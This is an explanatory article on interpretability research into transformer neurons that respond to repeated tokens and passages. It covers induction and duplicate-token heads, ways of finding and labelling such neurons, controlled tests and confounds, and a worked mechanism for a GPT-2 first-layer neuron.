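# Neurons in transformer language models that detect repeated text

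## What does it mean for a neuron to detect repeated text?

A transformer language model reads text and predicts how it continues. Part of this computation happens in neurons, of which even small models have many thousands. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every piece of text the model reads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for patterns in when activations are high. Some neurons' activations rise when a name comes up for the second time, or when a whole paragraph appears again. A repetition-detecting neuron is any neuron whose activation rises because text has occurred earlier in the context, which is everything the model has read so far.

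For example, a forum user writes "The bus to the lake leaves at nine from the old mill." Someone else replies, quotes the sentence in full, and adds "Does it run on Sunday?" The model processes both posts as one text. The activation of a neuron that detects the quotation should stay near zero throughout the original post, rise near the start of the quoted copy, stay high until the copy ends, and return to near zero at "Does".

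The starting point is vague because the quotation opens with "The", as do many sentences that quote nothing. A few words later, coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation. The word "the" also occurs twice within the original post, so a neuron that responds to any repeated word would already be active just before "old mill", before anything has been quoted. The table gives the match length for a few words. A word's match length is the number of consecutive words, up to and including that word, that match an earlier stretch of the text.

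| Word | Match length |
|---|---|
| "bus" in the original post | 0 |
| "the" before "old mill" in the original post | 1 |
| "The" at the start of the quotation | 1 |
| "bus" in the quotation | 2 |
| "lake" in the quotation | 5 |
| "mill" in the quotation | 12 |
| "Does" in the reply | 0 |

A neuron that detects repeated words should be active wherever the count is above zero. A neuron that detects repeated passages should be weakly active at a count of 1 and strongly active at 12.

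### Tokens, the residual stream and the two kinds of layer

Models do not actually read words. They read tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the division does not always fall where a person would put it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the case of the name Ralph: with a space in front it is a single token, but at the start of a paragraph or straight after an opening quotation mark it can split into "R" and "alph". So a quotation that looks exact on the screen can begin with different tokens from the original. (Some attention heads appear to specialise partly in this nuisance. At "R" they attend back to the whole name and raise the probability of "alph".)

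For each token position the model maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token itself. Every layer then reads from it and adds something to it, so that at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. A standard layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the latter usually called an MLP (for multi-layer perceptron). A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

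$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for each available position, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions' residual streams, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives the token's position a large weight. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use often, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

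The MLP part is where the neurons are. An MLP neuron is one element of the hidden layer of this block, after the activation function. Write $x_t$ for the residual stream that the MLP receives at position $t$. Neuron $j$ has a vector of input weights, a vector of output weights and an offset $b_j$, and it computes

$$a_j(t) = \sigma\left(w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot x_t + b_j\right)$$

and then adds $a_j(t)\,w^{\text{out}}_j$ to the stream. The dot product is large when $x_t$ points in roughly the direction of the input weights. The activation function $\sigma$ suppresses low values (the simplest version, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero). What the neuron adds is always a multiple of the same vector; only the amount varies. The input weights therefore settle when the neuron is active, and the output weights settle what its activity changes.

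Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated version with a second set of input weights. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for a single neuron of this type, which multiplies the output of the activation function by a second dot product, $w^{\text{gate}}_j \cdot x_t$, before applying the output weights. The second factor can be negative, in which case a neuron with a high value after $\sigma$ subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. "The activation" is therefore slightly ambiguous, and two studies of the same gated model could disagree about how active a neuron is only because one measured before the multiplication and the other after.

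A neuron that activates strongly on repeated text may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the activation must be large for two distinct concepts and changing it must affect the model's behaviour for both. Neurons that meet the activation condition are easy to find. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) show one that responds to a Dutch phrase around the words "de betrokken", to variations on the English "a fun, over the top", and to a phrase in Swedish. Someone who had collected only English examples would have described this neuron wrongly, and someone who looked only at quotations could make the same mistake.

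### Why attention has to come first

The MLP block applies the same transformation separately at every position, and its only input in the formula above is $x_t$. This poses a problem for a neuron that detects repetition, because whether "bus" has occurred before depends on other positions.

If a model had no attention layers, the residual stream would be the same at the first "bus" and the second, except for a component that encodes position in models like GPT-2. Position alone can't show that a token is repeated, since a quotation can begin anywhere. Apart from any effect of position, every neuron would respond the same way to both occurrences. Elhage and colleagues make a related point about the simplest possible transformer, which has no layers. It cannot move information between tokens, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which.

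So at the second "bus", an attention head must add a component to the residual stream that it did not add at the first, and the neuron's input weights must align with that component. The head can be in a much earlier layer than the neuron, because information in the residual stream persists until a later layer removes it.

Attention in these models is also causal, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. A neuron's activation at "bus" in the original post depends only on "The bus". Deleting the reply or pasting in ten more copies of the sentence after the original post would not change that activation. No neuron can therefore mark the first copy as "to be repeated". At most, a neuron could respond to the sort of sentence that people tend to quote, which would be predicting repetition from content. Experimenters can compare a neuron's activation on the same token in the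 first and second copies. If the neuron detects repetition, its activation should always be higher in the second.

The restriction comes from causal attention, not from neurons themselves. In protein language models such as ESM-3, attention runs in both directions along a chain of amino acids, so a neuron could in principle mark both copies of a repeated segment. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports that some of ESM-3's MLP neurons activate more strongly within repeated segments. Some of these are active on all the relevant tokens, and others only in particular sequences. They are a useful parallel from outside text, but the first-copy/second-copy test does not apply to them.

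### Two attention heads that register a repeat

Researchers have described two types of attention head that could supply the information the neuron needs to detect repeated text. Both are easiest to explain with the pattern A B ... A, where the model has just reached the second A. In the forum example, A is "bus" and B is "to".

A duplicate-token head attends from the second occurrence of a token to the first, and adds a signal to the residual stream at the second occurrence that the token is a duplicate. Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified such heads in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), while studying how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and one way to find it is to rule out the name that occurs twice. The duplicate-token heads are active at the second "John" and attend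 mainly to the first.

When a text contains A followed by B, and A later appears again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position, so that the residual stream at B records that the previous token was A. The induction head matches the current token against that information and so attends to B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turns this behavior into a test that doesn't require inspecting the weights. The test gives the model a sequence of random tokens twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and its output raises that token's score. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be recalling a phrase from training.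 On ordinary text, the same heads would continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat".

Induction heads, like duplicate-token heads, can signal that a token is repeated. An induction head has a proper match to attend to only if A has occurred before, so its output carries the information that A is a duplicate, whether or not its prediction of B is useful. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads in GPT-2 small did the same job as duplicate-token heads on the Mary-and-John sentences. A neuron in a later layer could use the output of either kind of head.

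More recent evidence indicates that the signal is present in the activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines head 3.0 on the same kind of sentence. The head matches the repeated "John" to its earlier occurrence and outputs what the paper calls a "duplicate token" signal. One component from the analysis is active on repeats of names and other tokens. In separate tests, it ranked first for duplicate tokens and second for duplicate names.

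None of this shows that an MLP neuron responds to the signal. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs in their main experiments. In preliminary checks, they disabled the MLP layers one at a time, and the model still did the task well except when they disabled the first. When they disabled all the later MLP layers together, the model could no longer do the task. The task therefore requires something from the MLPs, but these checks don't show which neurons provide it or whether it involves detecting repetition.

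### Why the early work on induction heads had no such neurons

Induction heads are among the best understood parts of any language model, but the research on them mostly did not cover the neurons around them. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in two-layer "attention-only" models, which have no MLP blocks and therefore no MLP neurons. They left out MLP layers because they had made much less progress on them than on attention, and they call the omission "a major weakness" of their work.

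Olsson and colleagues then studied 34 transformers of various sizes, including full models, which have both attention and MLP layers, like every language model in wide use. They still focused on heads, asking whether induction heads account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They rate their evidence for this as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and only correlational for large models.

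A two-layer attention-only model has no neurons, yet it can find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Copying, at least in this simple form, therefore doesn't require a neuron that detects repetition. If full transformers have such neurons, the neurons presumably either contribute something beyond simple copying or share work that attention heads could do alone.

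### A repeated token, a repeated passage and a loop

"Repetition" in this literature covers three situations, and results about one often get cited as if they were about another.

- A token has occurred before. The second "the" in the original forum post qualifies, and so does the second "John". Match length can be 1, and the surrounding words can be completely different.
- A passage has occurred before. The quoted sentence is a run of tokens in the same order as an earlier run, put there by whoever wrote the text.
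- The model's own output has fallen into a loop, producing the same sequence over and over.

Each situation includes the one before it, since a loop repeats passages and a repeated passage repeats tokens. This overlap causes most of the confusion, because a neuron that is active during a loop may be responding only to tokens that have already occurred. *Repetition Neurons* (2024), by Hiraoka and Inui, selects neurons by how much their average activation rises once a generated text has started to repeat, so its narrower term "repetition neuron" is based on loops. This method does not establish whether those neurons would also be active on a sentence that a forum user quoted once.

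The inclusion suggests how to tell them apart. If we shuffle the words of the quoted sentence, every word has still occurred before, so a neuron for repeated tokens should stay active, while a neuron for repeated passages should become nearly inactive. To distinguish a neuron for repeated passages from one for loops, we can give the model a text written by someone else that contains a single copy of an earlier passage.

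Detecting a repeat is also different from producing one. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes the induction circuit as two heads that "detect and continue repeated subsequences", so those heads do both. A neuron can detect repeats without producing them, because its input weights determine when it activates and its output weights determine what it does to the prediction. A neuron that is active on every quotation might make the copied word more likely, make it less likely, or leave it alone and affect something else.

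The Mary-and-John sentences show that detecting a repeat can steer a model away from repeating it. Some attention heads detect that "John" is a repeat, and others use that signal to suppress attention to the name, which keeps the model from predicting "John" again. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the other name the higher probability in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. So a neuron's high activation on repeated text is evidence that it detects repetition, but not, by itself, evidence that it makes the model repeat anything.

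### The first reports of such neurons

By 2021, researchers at Anthropic, the AI company where Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues worked, were informally exploring what goes on inside transformers, and they recorded talks about some of this work. The introduction to the recordings, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, describes them as "very informal thoughts", warns that errors are quite possible, and says the 2021 framework paper has superseded the earliest of them. It does not mention neurons for repeated text, so it cannot support a claim about who noticed them first.

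Foote and colleagues reported a firmer early observation, in writing and in a full transformer. Their model had six layers, with 3,072 neurons per layer, and used an activation function called SoLU, designed to make single neurons easier to interpret. For every neuron, they built a small graph from texts on which it was highly active, showing which tokens activated it and which earlier tokens the activation depended on. They then searched for graphs in which the same token appeared in both roles. They found many neurons that activate on repeated tokens, and they single out one that responds to a wide range of apparently unrelated tokens, provided that the tokens belong to a repeated sequence such as "ab...ab".

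The pattern "ab...ab" requires two tokens to recur in the same order, which is the shortest thing that could count as a repeated passage. It is harder to say whether the neuron would track a quotation of fifty tokens, because Foote and colleagues made their graphs by cutting each text down to the shortest context that preserved at least half the neuron's activation. A neuron that responded to only two matching tokens would produce the same graph as one that reached half its activation after two and kept rising over a long quotation. They say the neuron "appears to be" an "in-context learning neuron", but that label claims more than the graph can support.

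Neurons that look like passage detectors also appear on Neuronpedia, a public website where people and language models write short descriptions of neurons in well-known models. One description of neuron 7 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small reads "phrases, keywords, or statistics, but only when repeated (excluding the first mention)". In another, the neuron responds to text repeated after a line break. These two descriptions closely match the forum example, including the inactivity on the first copy that causal attention requires. In a third, which GPT-4 Turbo generated, the neuron responds to usernames, links and numerical values, with no mention of repetition. The three may be compatible, since usernames and links often recur in forum threads, but the neuron may instead be polysemantic, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. None of them has a score for how well it predicts the neuron's activations,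 so neuron 7 is a good candidate for a test.

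## How do researchers find these neurons and test what they respond to?

Even a small model has too many neurons to test each one by hand, so researchers need a quick way to find candidates before they run careful experiments on a few. Usually they run the model over a large collection of text, record every neuron's activation at every token, and keep the passages where each neuron was most active, called its top dataset examples. Someone then reads a neuron's examples and tries to say what they have in common.

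### Reading the strongest examples

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used this kind of reading in *Softmax Linear Units* to measure whether neurons are easier to interpret with the SoLU activation function. SoLU lets large values in a layer suppress small ones, so inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0.

For each neuron, a rater (one of the authors) typically saw 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with the active tokens in shades of red. The rater had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or anything to do with music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The main comparison covered 600 neurons, 60 from each model in five pairs that ranged from 1 to 64 layers. Raters did not know which model a neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they judged about 35% of neurons interpretable with the standard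 activation function and about 60% with SoLU. At 64 layers, the difference was smaller, with 33% interpretable for the standard function and 42% for SoLU.

These rates reflect first impressions. Raters did not see texts that fitted the supposed rule but left the neuron inactive, unless one happened to be in the same snippet. One of the three raters was less willing to ignore weak activations and passed only about 20% of the standard neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. The researchers later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. Top examples show whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active. The researchers had hoped this would also reveal a good deal about the rest of its activation range, but further experiments made them doubt that.

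Weak activations matter a lot for repetition. A neuron for repeated words and a neuron for repeated passages can have the same top examples, because both are strongly active on a long quotation. They differ in their activation at a match length of 1, which a list of the 20 strongest activations won't show.

Some newer work samples examples from a wider range of activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) divides activations into 20 bins and draws examples from across them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, but for SAE features (directions that a separately trained network finds in a model's activations) rather than neurons.

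Gated models add a complication, because a neuron's final activation is a product of two numbers that can each be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, present a viewer that shows separate examples for each of the four sign combinations. They describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights point towards the word "again". In three of the combinations its examples have no obvious connection with "again". In the fourth, which accounts for about 17% of its activations, both numbers are negative and "again" is often the correct next word. A list of the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this. (The neuron is also a warning about labels. It helps the model write "once again", which is a different job from noticing that text has occurred before.)

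### Why repetition is hard to see in a snippet

A rater may not recognize a neuron that detects repeated passages. Suppose its red tokens are "bus to the lake leaves at nine" in the first snippet, part of a software licence in the second, and a list of chess moves in the third. These tokens share no topic, part of speech or language, so a rater with ninety seconds per neuron could easily mark this one as uninterpretable. Language models that write labels have similar trouble. *Circuit Insights* reports that prompting them with highlighted tokens often produces vague answers like "variety of words on variety of topics", which would fit a repetition detector's tokens but leave out the fact that they are repeated.

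The red tokens have one thing in common, which is that each has an earlier copy in the text. That copy is not highlighted because the neuron was inactive there. The reader has to look for it in the unhighlighted text, and the snippet may not include it.

Snippets vary widely in length. Neuroscope, a website that Nanda built, shows the 20 texts on which each neuron is most active, though Gerstner and Schütze note that it does not keep up with newer models. The texts that Foote and colleagues took from the site are each 1,024 tokens long, which is enough for most forum quotations. Automatic labelling usually works with much less text. OpenAI's large labelling project used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows the token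 in question with up to 32 tokens before it. *np_max-act-logits*, one of Neuronpedia's labelling methods, shows 24 tokens around the strongest activation.

The forum sentence is only 12 words, so a 32-token excerpt ending at the quoted "mill" would probably contain both copies. If three other people had posted in between, the excerpt would not include the original.

Short excerpts cause two problems. If the model processes only 64 tokens, a neuron cannot respond to a copy 300 tokens back. Its top examples will come from texts that repeat themselves at close range, such as lists and choruses, so a general repetition detector can look like a list detector. If the model processes a long text and the display crops it afterwards, the crop can remove the earlier copy that the neuron responded to, and researchers may see no pattern in the examples.

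### Labels written by language models

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five text excerpts with the highest activations, as tokens paired with activation values, and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 neurons got descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. It adds that even a high-scoring description may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation.

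The format of the text given to the labelling model matters more for repetition than for most properties. Lee and colleagues tried several alternatives to OpenAI's format. The best on average, which they call Summary, shows the plain excerpt followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, it raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. But if the excerpt contains "bus" twice and "bus" is on the list, the list doesn't show which one was active. The labelling model needs that information to describe a neuron that responds to the second copy and not the first. Another of their formats preserves it by putting square brackets around the active tokens, so that format can be better for repetition neurons even though it scored slightly lower than Summary on average with GPT-3.5.

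A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate either. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored 0.8 or more and wrote new test sentences for each. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active. Among these neurons, OpenAI's score was almost unrelated to how well the description did on the new test (correlation −0.1).

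Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. The original score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001", the description is wrong about "2001". It can still get a perfect score, because five random excerpts will hardly ever contain "2001". The score could also miss that a description like "phrases repeated from earlier in the text" is too broad. Long repeated passages are rare in random 64-token excerpts, so a neuron that responded only to repeated web addresses could be given this description without lowering the score.

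Many labels have no score. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4 Turbo's label for neuron 176 in layer 3 of GPT-2 small begins "repeated units, parts of words, or short phrases". The label comes from a modified version of OpenAI's method, which the site lists as Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*. The page is marked "No Scores" and "No Known Activations", so a visitor has no example text to check the label against. The label is a reason to test the neuron but little evidence that it detects repetition, since the rest of it describes these units as "often found in sequences", which could as easily describe the items of a list.

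Better instructions for the labelling model may help a little. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several language-model agents label a neuron together, and the labelling agent's prompt includes the rule that activations can depend only on earlier words. This directs the agent to the right place to look for the cause of a repetition response, provided that the excerpt includes those words.

### Turning examples into a graph

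Foote and colleagues also started from top examples, but their method, Neuron to Graph, edits each example and reruns the model to find out which earlier tokens matter.

1. Find the token with the highest activation. Starting from that token alone, add earlier tokens one at a time until the activation reaches half its value in the full text.
2. Replace each of the remaining earlier tokens with a padding token and measure how much the activation changes. This gives each token a saliency, a measure of how much the neuron depends on it.
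3. Ask a second model, DistilBERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, for likely substitutes for each important token. Keep a substitute if the activation stays above half.
4. Merge the resulting sequences into a graph, with placeholders where the neuron needs some token but any token will do.

If $e$ is the position of the most active token and $a(e; \cdot)$ is the activation there, the first step looks for the latest starting point $s$ at which

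$$\frac{a(e;\, x_s \ldots x_e)}{a(e;\, x_1 \ldots x_e)} \ge 0.5$$

This improves on reading snippets because step 2 removes the earlier copy to test whether it matters. Building graphs for all the neurons in the model took about 48 hours on one graphics card. Researchers can then search the graphs, and they found the "ab...ab" neuron this way without having to guess in advance which words it would respond to.

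The graph is an awkward way to describe such a neuron, though. Suppose the neuron is most active at "to" in the quoted "bus to". Step 2 would mark the original "bus" as important, and step 3 might then replace it with "train". The text would now have "train to" first and "bus to" later, so the repetition would be broken and the activation would drop. The method would discard this substitute and nearly every other one, because it changes one token at a time and a repetition survives only if both copies change together. The finished graph would list the pairs of tokens that happened to repeat in the sample texts and would hardly generalise beyond them. Each placeholder also stands for exactly one token, so the graph would record each example's repeat distance as part of the rule.

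A graph of specific tokens can show that a neuron depends on an earlier copy in several unrelated cases, but it can't represent the general rule "the same token as before, whatever it was". For the "ab...ab" neuron, people inferred that rule from the tokens listed in the graph. The inference is reasonable when the tokens have nothing else in common, but ten or twenty texts can't rule out that the neuron responds only to a narrower category, such as repeated names or repeated rare tokens.

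The same limitation affects how well the graphs predict activations. Foote and colleagues built each graph from half of a neuron's 20 top examples and tested it on the other half. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only when a graph predicts most of the real activations and few false ones. The average score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. They attribute the decline to more complex behaviour in later layers, where neurons also tend to need longer contexts. They suggest matching abstract concepts instead of exact tokens. A repetition neuron could get a low score even though its rule is simple to state.

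### Starting from repeated text

Researchers can also start with the text, collecting repeated and unrepeated passages and looking for neurons whose activations distinguish the two. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, did this with Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. He mainly studied text that the model had memorised in training, such as famous speeches, but he also applied the method to repetition within the context.

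For each activation in the model he computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average values in units of their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{repeated}} - M_{\text{other}}}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}$$

He counted a value of 1 or more as effective separation. He then used only the best single MLP activation in each layer to classify tokens as repeated or not. He also trained probes, small classifiers that take a whole vector of activations as input. Both methods reached nearly 100% accuracy. For memorised text, the best MLP activation, in layer 10, reached 99%, and the probes reached 99.9%.

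This is the clearest evidence so far that one number in an MLP can separate repeated from unrepeated text in an ordinary language model, but it does not show that the number belongs to a repetition-detecting neuron in the sense used here.

High accuracy at detecting repetition doesn't show whether a neuron's values are higher or lower on repeated text. Slonski's showcase neuron for memorisation is similarly lower on memorised text, with values around −6 on a memorised speech and around 2 on an unfamiliar one. These values must come from before the activation function, because Pythia uses GELU, whose output never goes below about −0.17. After GELU, such a neuron would output nearly zero on the text it is said to detect.

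At the output of layer 11, more than half of all activations separated repeated from unrepeated tokens. Slonski considers it unlikely that so much of the model is devoted to repetition. Many of these activations probably track something correlated with repetition.

His results on repetition do not distinguish match lengths, so they don't show whether the best activation responds to single repeated words or only to longer passages. A further test with the probe gives a hint about this. He placed five copies of a speech, either exact or rewritten with synonyms, before the speech itself and measured the probe's output on a scale from 0 to 100.

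| Earlier text | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Five rewritten versions | 21.5 | 62.4 | 86.8 | 51.6 | 44.6 |
| Five exact copies | 4.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The signal is absent in the first layer and complete by layer 3. The rewritten versions also produce a strong response, although long exact matches should be rare in them. The probe may be detecting short matches on the words that the rewriting left unchanged, or looser similarity. Since the probe reads many activations together, the table doesn't show that any single neuron behaves this way.

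One way to avoid mislabeling a neuron is to compare its activity with several possible descriptions. *Induction Meets Biology* does this for protein models. Its list of concepts includes "tokens within repeated regions", each of the 20 standard amino acids, and groups of amino acids with shared biochemical properties. If a neuron is active in a repeat only because the repeat is full of one amino acid, the list includes that amino acid as a better description.

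Researchers can also find candidates by scoring every neuron on how much its activation changes at the start of a loop, as *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) does. Or they can look for neurons whose input weights align with the output of attention heads that detect repeats.

### A test for a single candidate

Researchers can test a candidate neuron with a small experiment, however they found the neuron. They can create three blocks of 40 random tokens each, B, C and D, with no token repeated within or across blocks. They then run the model on four texts of two blocks each and record the neuron's activation at the 20th token of the second block in each text.

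- B followed by B. The measured token ends a match of 20 tokens.
- C followed by B. The tokens in the second block and their positions are the same, but the first copy is gone.
- B in shuffled order, followed by B. Every token has occurred before, but (if the shuffle leaves no neighbours together) no two in the same order.
- C followed by D. The position is the same, with different tokens and no repetition.

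The table shows what four kinds of neuron might do. All the activations are invented.

| Text | Match length | Neuron for repeated passages | Neuron for repeated words | Neuron for one particular token | Neuron for late positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then B | 20 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| C, then B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Shuffled B, then B | 1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| C, then D | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

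All four neurons are active in the first row, so a researcher who only tried repeated text would accept all of them. Replacing the first copy eliminates the last two, whose activations don't change. The shuffled copy separates the first two. A simple way to express the difference is the share of the repetition response that depends on order:

$$\frac{a_{\text{repeat}} - a_{\text{shuffled}}}{a_{\text{repeat}} - a_{\text{replaced}}}$$

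For the passage neuron, this share is (2.4 − 0.2) / (2.4 − 0.0), or about 0.92. For the word neuron, it is (2.1 − 1.9) / (2.1 − 0.1), or 0.10. The share is meaningful only if the denominator is clearly above zero, which means that the neuron responds to repetition. A real test would average over many random blocks and many measured tokens. It would also need first copies of different lengths, because a neuron whose response depends on only two matching tokens would get the same high share as one whose response depends on twenty.

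Random tokens are a limited test because they don't resemble what people usually write. A neuron that detects quotations in forum threads might need ordinary sentences, or even the layout of a forum, and would then fail this test even though it does detect repeated text. The natural follow-up is to run the four conditions again with real sentences, although more can go wrong with them.

### What else can look like repetition

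**Particular tokens and phrases.** In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched the OPT models for neurons that detect a handful of tokens. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 such neurons, including one for "weather" in its various spellings. They also found neurons specialised for sequences of two and three tokens. Documents about the weather often repeat the word, so the "weather" neuron's top examples may contain a lot of repetition even though the neuron responds to the word itself. Slonski found a subtler version of this problem in Pythia, a neuron whose values on "the" form a separate cluster. Such a neuron could distort a comparison between different words in the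 two groups, so the test above always measures the same token.

Voita and colleagues found neurons whose activity depends largely or entirely on the token's position in the text. In the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons in the second layer divide all the positions among them. Because a second copy always comes later than the first, a neuron that switches on after token 50 can seem to detect repetition in a test that only compares the two copies. Researchers can remove this problem by putting unrelated text of varying length before the first copy and comparing conditions at the same position.

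A neuron that responds to topic can be mistaken for a repetition detector. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies first-layer neurons that respond to general properties of the surrounding text. To a good approximation, each earlier token adds its own contribution to the neuron's input, so the order of the tokens matters little. If the forum thread is about buses, a neuron for public transport could be more active in the quotation than in the original post because more transport words precede the quotation. Replacing the first copy with a recipe would lower the neuron's activation, as it would for a real repetition detector. Shuffling the first copy would not, so the neuron would look like a detector of repeated words. With real sentences, a useful extra control is a first block on the same topic that shares as few words as possible with the second.

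Lists and tables repeat commas, bullet marks, units and whole openings of lines while the content changes, so a neuron that appears to detect repeated text may be responding to the layout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues mention a neuron that seems to help the model parse the columns of plain-text tables, and the texts that activate it most would presumably contain many repeated characters. To tell the two apart, researchers can also test a neuron on a list whose items have little in common and on a quotation in running prose.

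A neuron that responds to the model's certainty can be mistaken for a passage detector, because the next token is easy to predict once a quotation is under way. Such an MLP neuron would be active on B followed by B, inactive when C replaces the first copy, and mostly inactive after the shuffle, so its results would match a passage detector's in all four conditions. Slonski found that element 1668 of the residual stream tracks how certain the model is. Its values are lower when the model gives its top prediction a high probability (the correlation is about −0.7 at layer 13), and this happens with repeated text, memorised text and other easy cases. The opening of the Gettysburg Address is a useful control, because a model that has memorised it can predict "seven years ago" after "Four score and" with no earlier copy in the context.

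## How can a neuron tell that a word has appeared before?

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, neuron 1168 tends to become active on a word that has occurred before, if the earlier occurrences are far enough back. An informal analysis of the model's weights on the research forum LessWrong traces this behavior to an attention head that attends to earlier copies of a token. The head also picks up the positions of those copies, which changes the neuron's input. The neuron responds to single tokens regardless of the surrounding words, so it can't match whole phrases.

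The position information comes from the starting vector of GPT-2's residual stream. For token $t$ at position $i$, this vector is $E[t] + P[i]$, where $E[t]$ is the token's embedding and $P[i]$ is the position's embedding. The model learned both in training, with one position embedding for each of its 1,024 positions.

### Three heads that attend to copies

Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 0.5 is the sixth head of the first layer. Three of the twelve heads in that layer are duplicate-token heads, which include the current token as one of the copies.

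| Head | Attention that goes to copies | Which copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost all | Mostly nearby ones, with an exponential decline over distance |
| 0.5 | Almost all | All of them about equally, with a slight decline over distance |
| 0.10 | About a quarter | Mostly nearby ones |

*Positional kernels of attention heads* reaches the same division by calculating how each head would spread its attention if every token were identical. Head 0.5 would spread its attention almost evenly. Head 0.10 is a borderline case. It attends fairly evenly when there is no copy to find, so *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* groups it with five heads that average over roughly the last 50 tokens.

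A "nearby" copy can be 100 positions back. Wang and colleagues measured every head's attention on random tokens that recurred 100 positions later, and head 0.1 was among the three that attended most to the earlier copy. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test. On ordinary web text, it attended strongly to the current token, and also to the earlier copy when the current token was a repeated name.

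Head 0.5 matters most for neuron 1168 because only it can attend to a copy hundreds of tokens back. It behaves differently on some very common tokens, including the full stop, the comma and "and", which it seems to treat as a group. *Positional kernels of attention heads* suggests that later induction heads may use its output, but does not test this.

### How a copy shifts the position signal

Suppose that token $t$ is at position $n$ and that its copies are at positions $i_1, \ldots, i_m$, where the last of these is $n$ itself. The head gives copy $k$ a weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to 1. Leaving out a rescaling step, the head averages the copies' starting vectors:

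$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k \left(E[t] + P[i_k]\right) = E[t] + \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k P[i_k]$$

The token part is the same however many copies there are, because every copy has the same embedding. Only the position part changes. It is $P[n]$, the current position, if the token is new, and a mixture of the current position and earlier ones if the token is a repeat.

A neuron can respond to this difference if its input weights are sensitive to position. Let $p(i)$ be the amount that $P[i]$ adds to the neuron's input after passing through head 0.5. This comes from multiplying $P[i]$ by the head's weights and then by the neuron's input weights, so it doesn't require running the model on any text. A repeated token changes the neuron's input, compared with a new token at the same position, by

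$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k \left(p(i_k) - p(n)\right)$$

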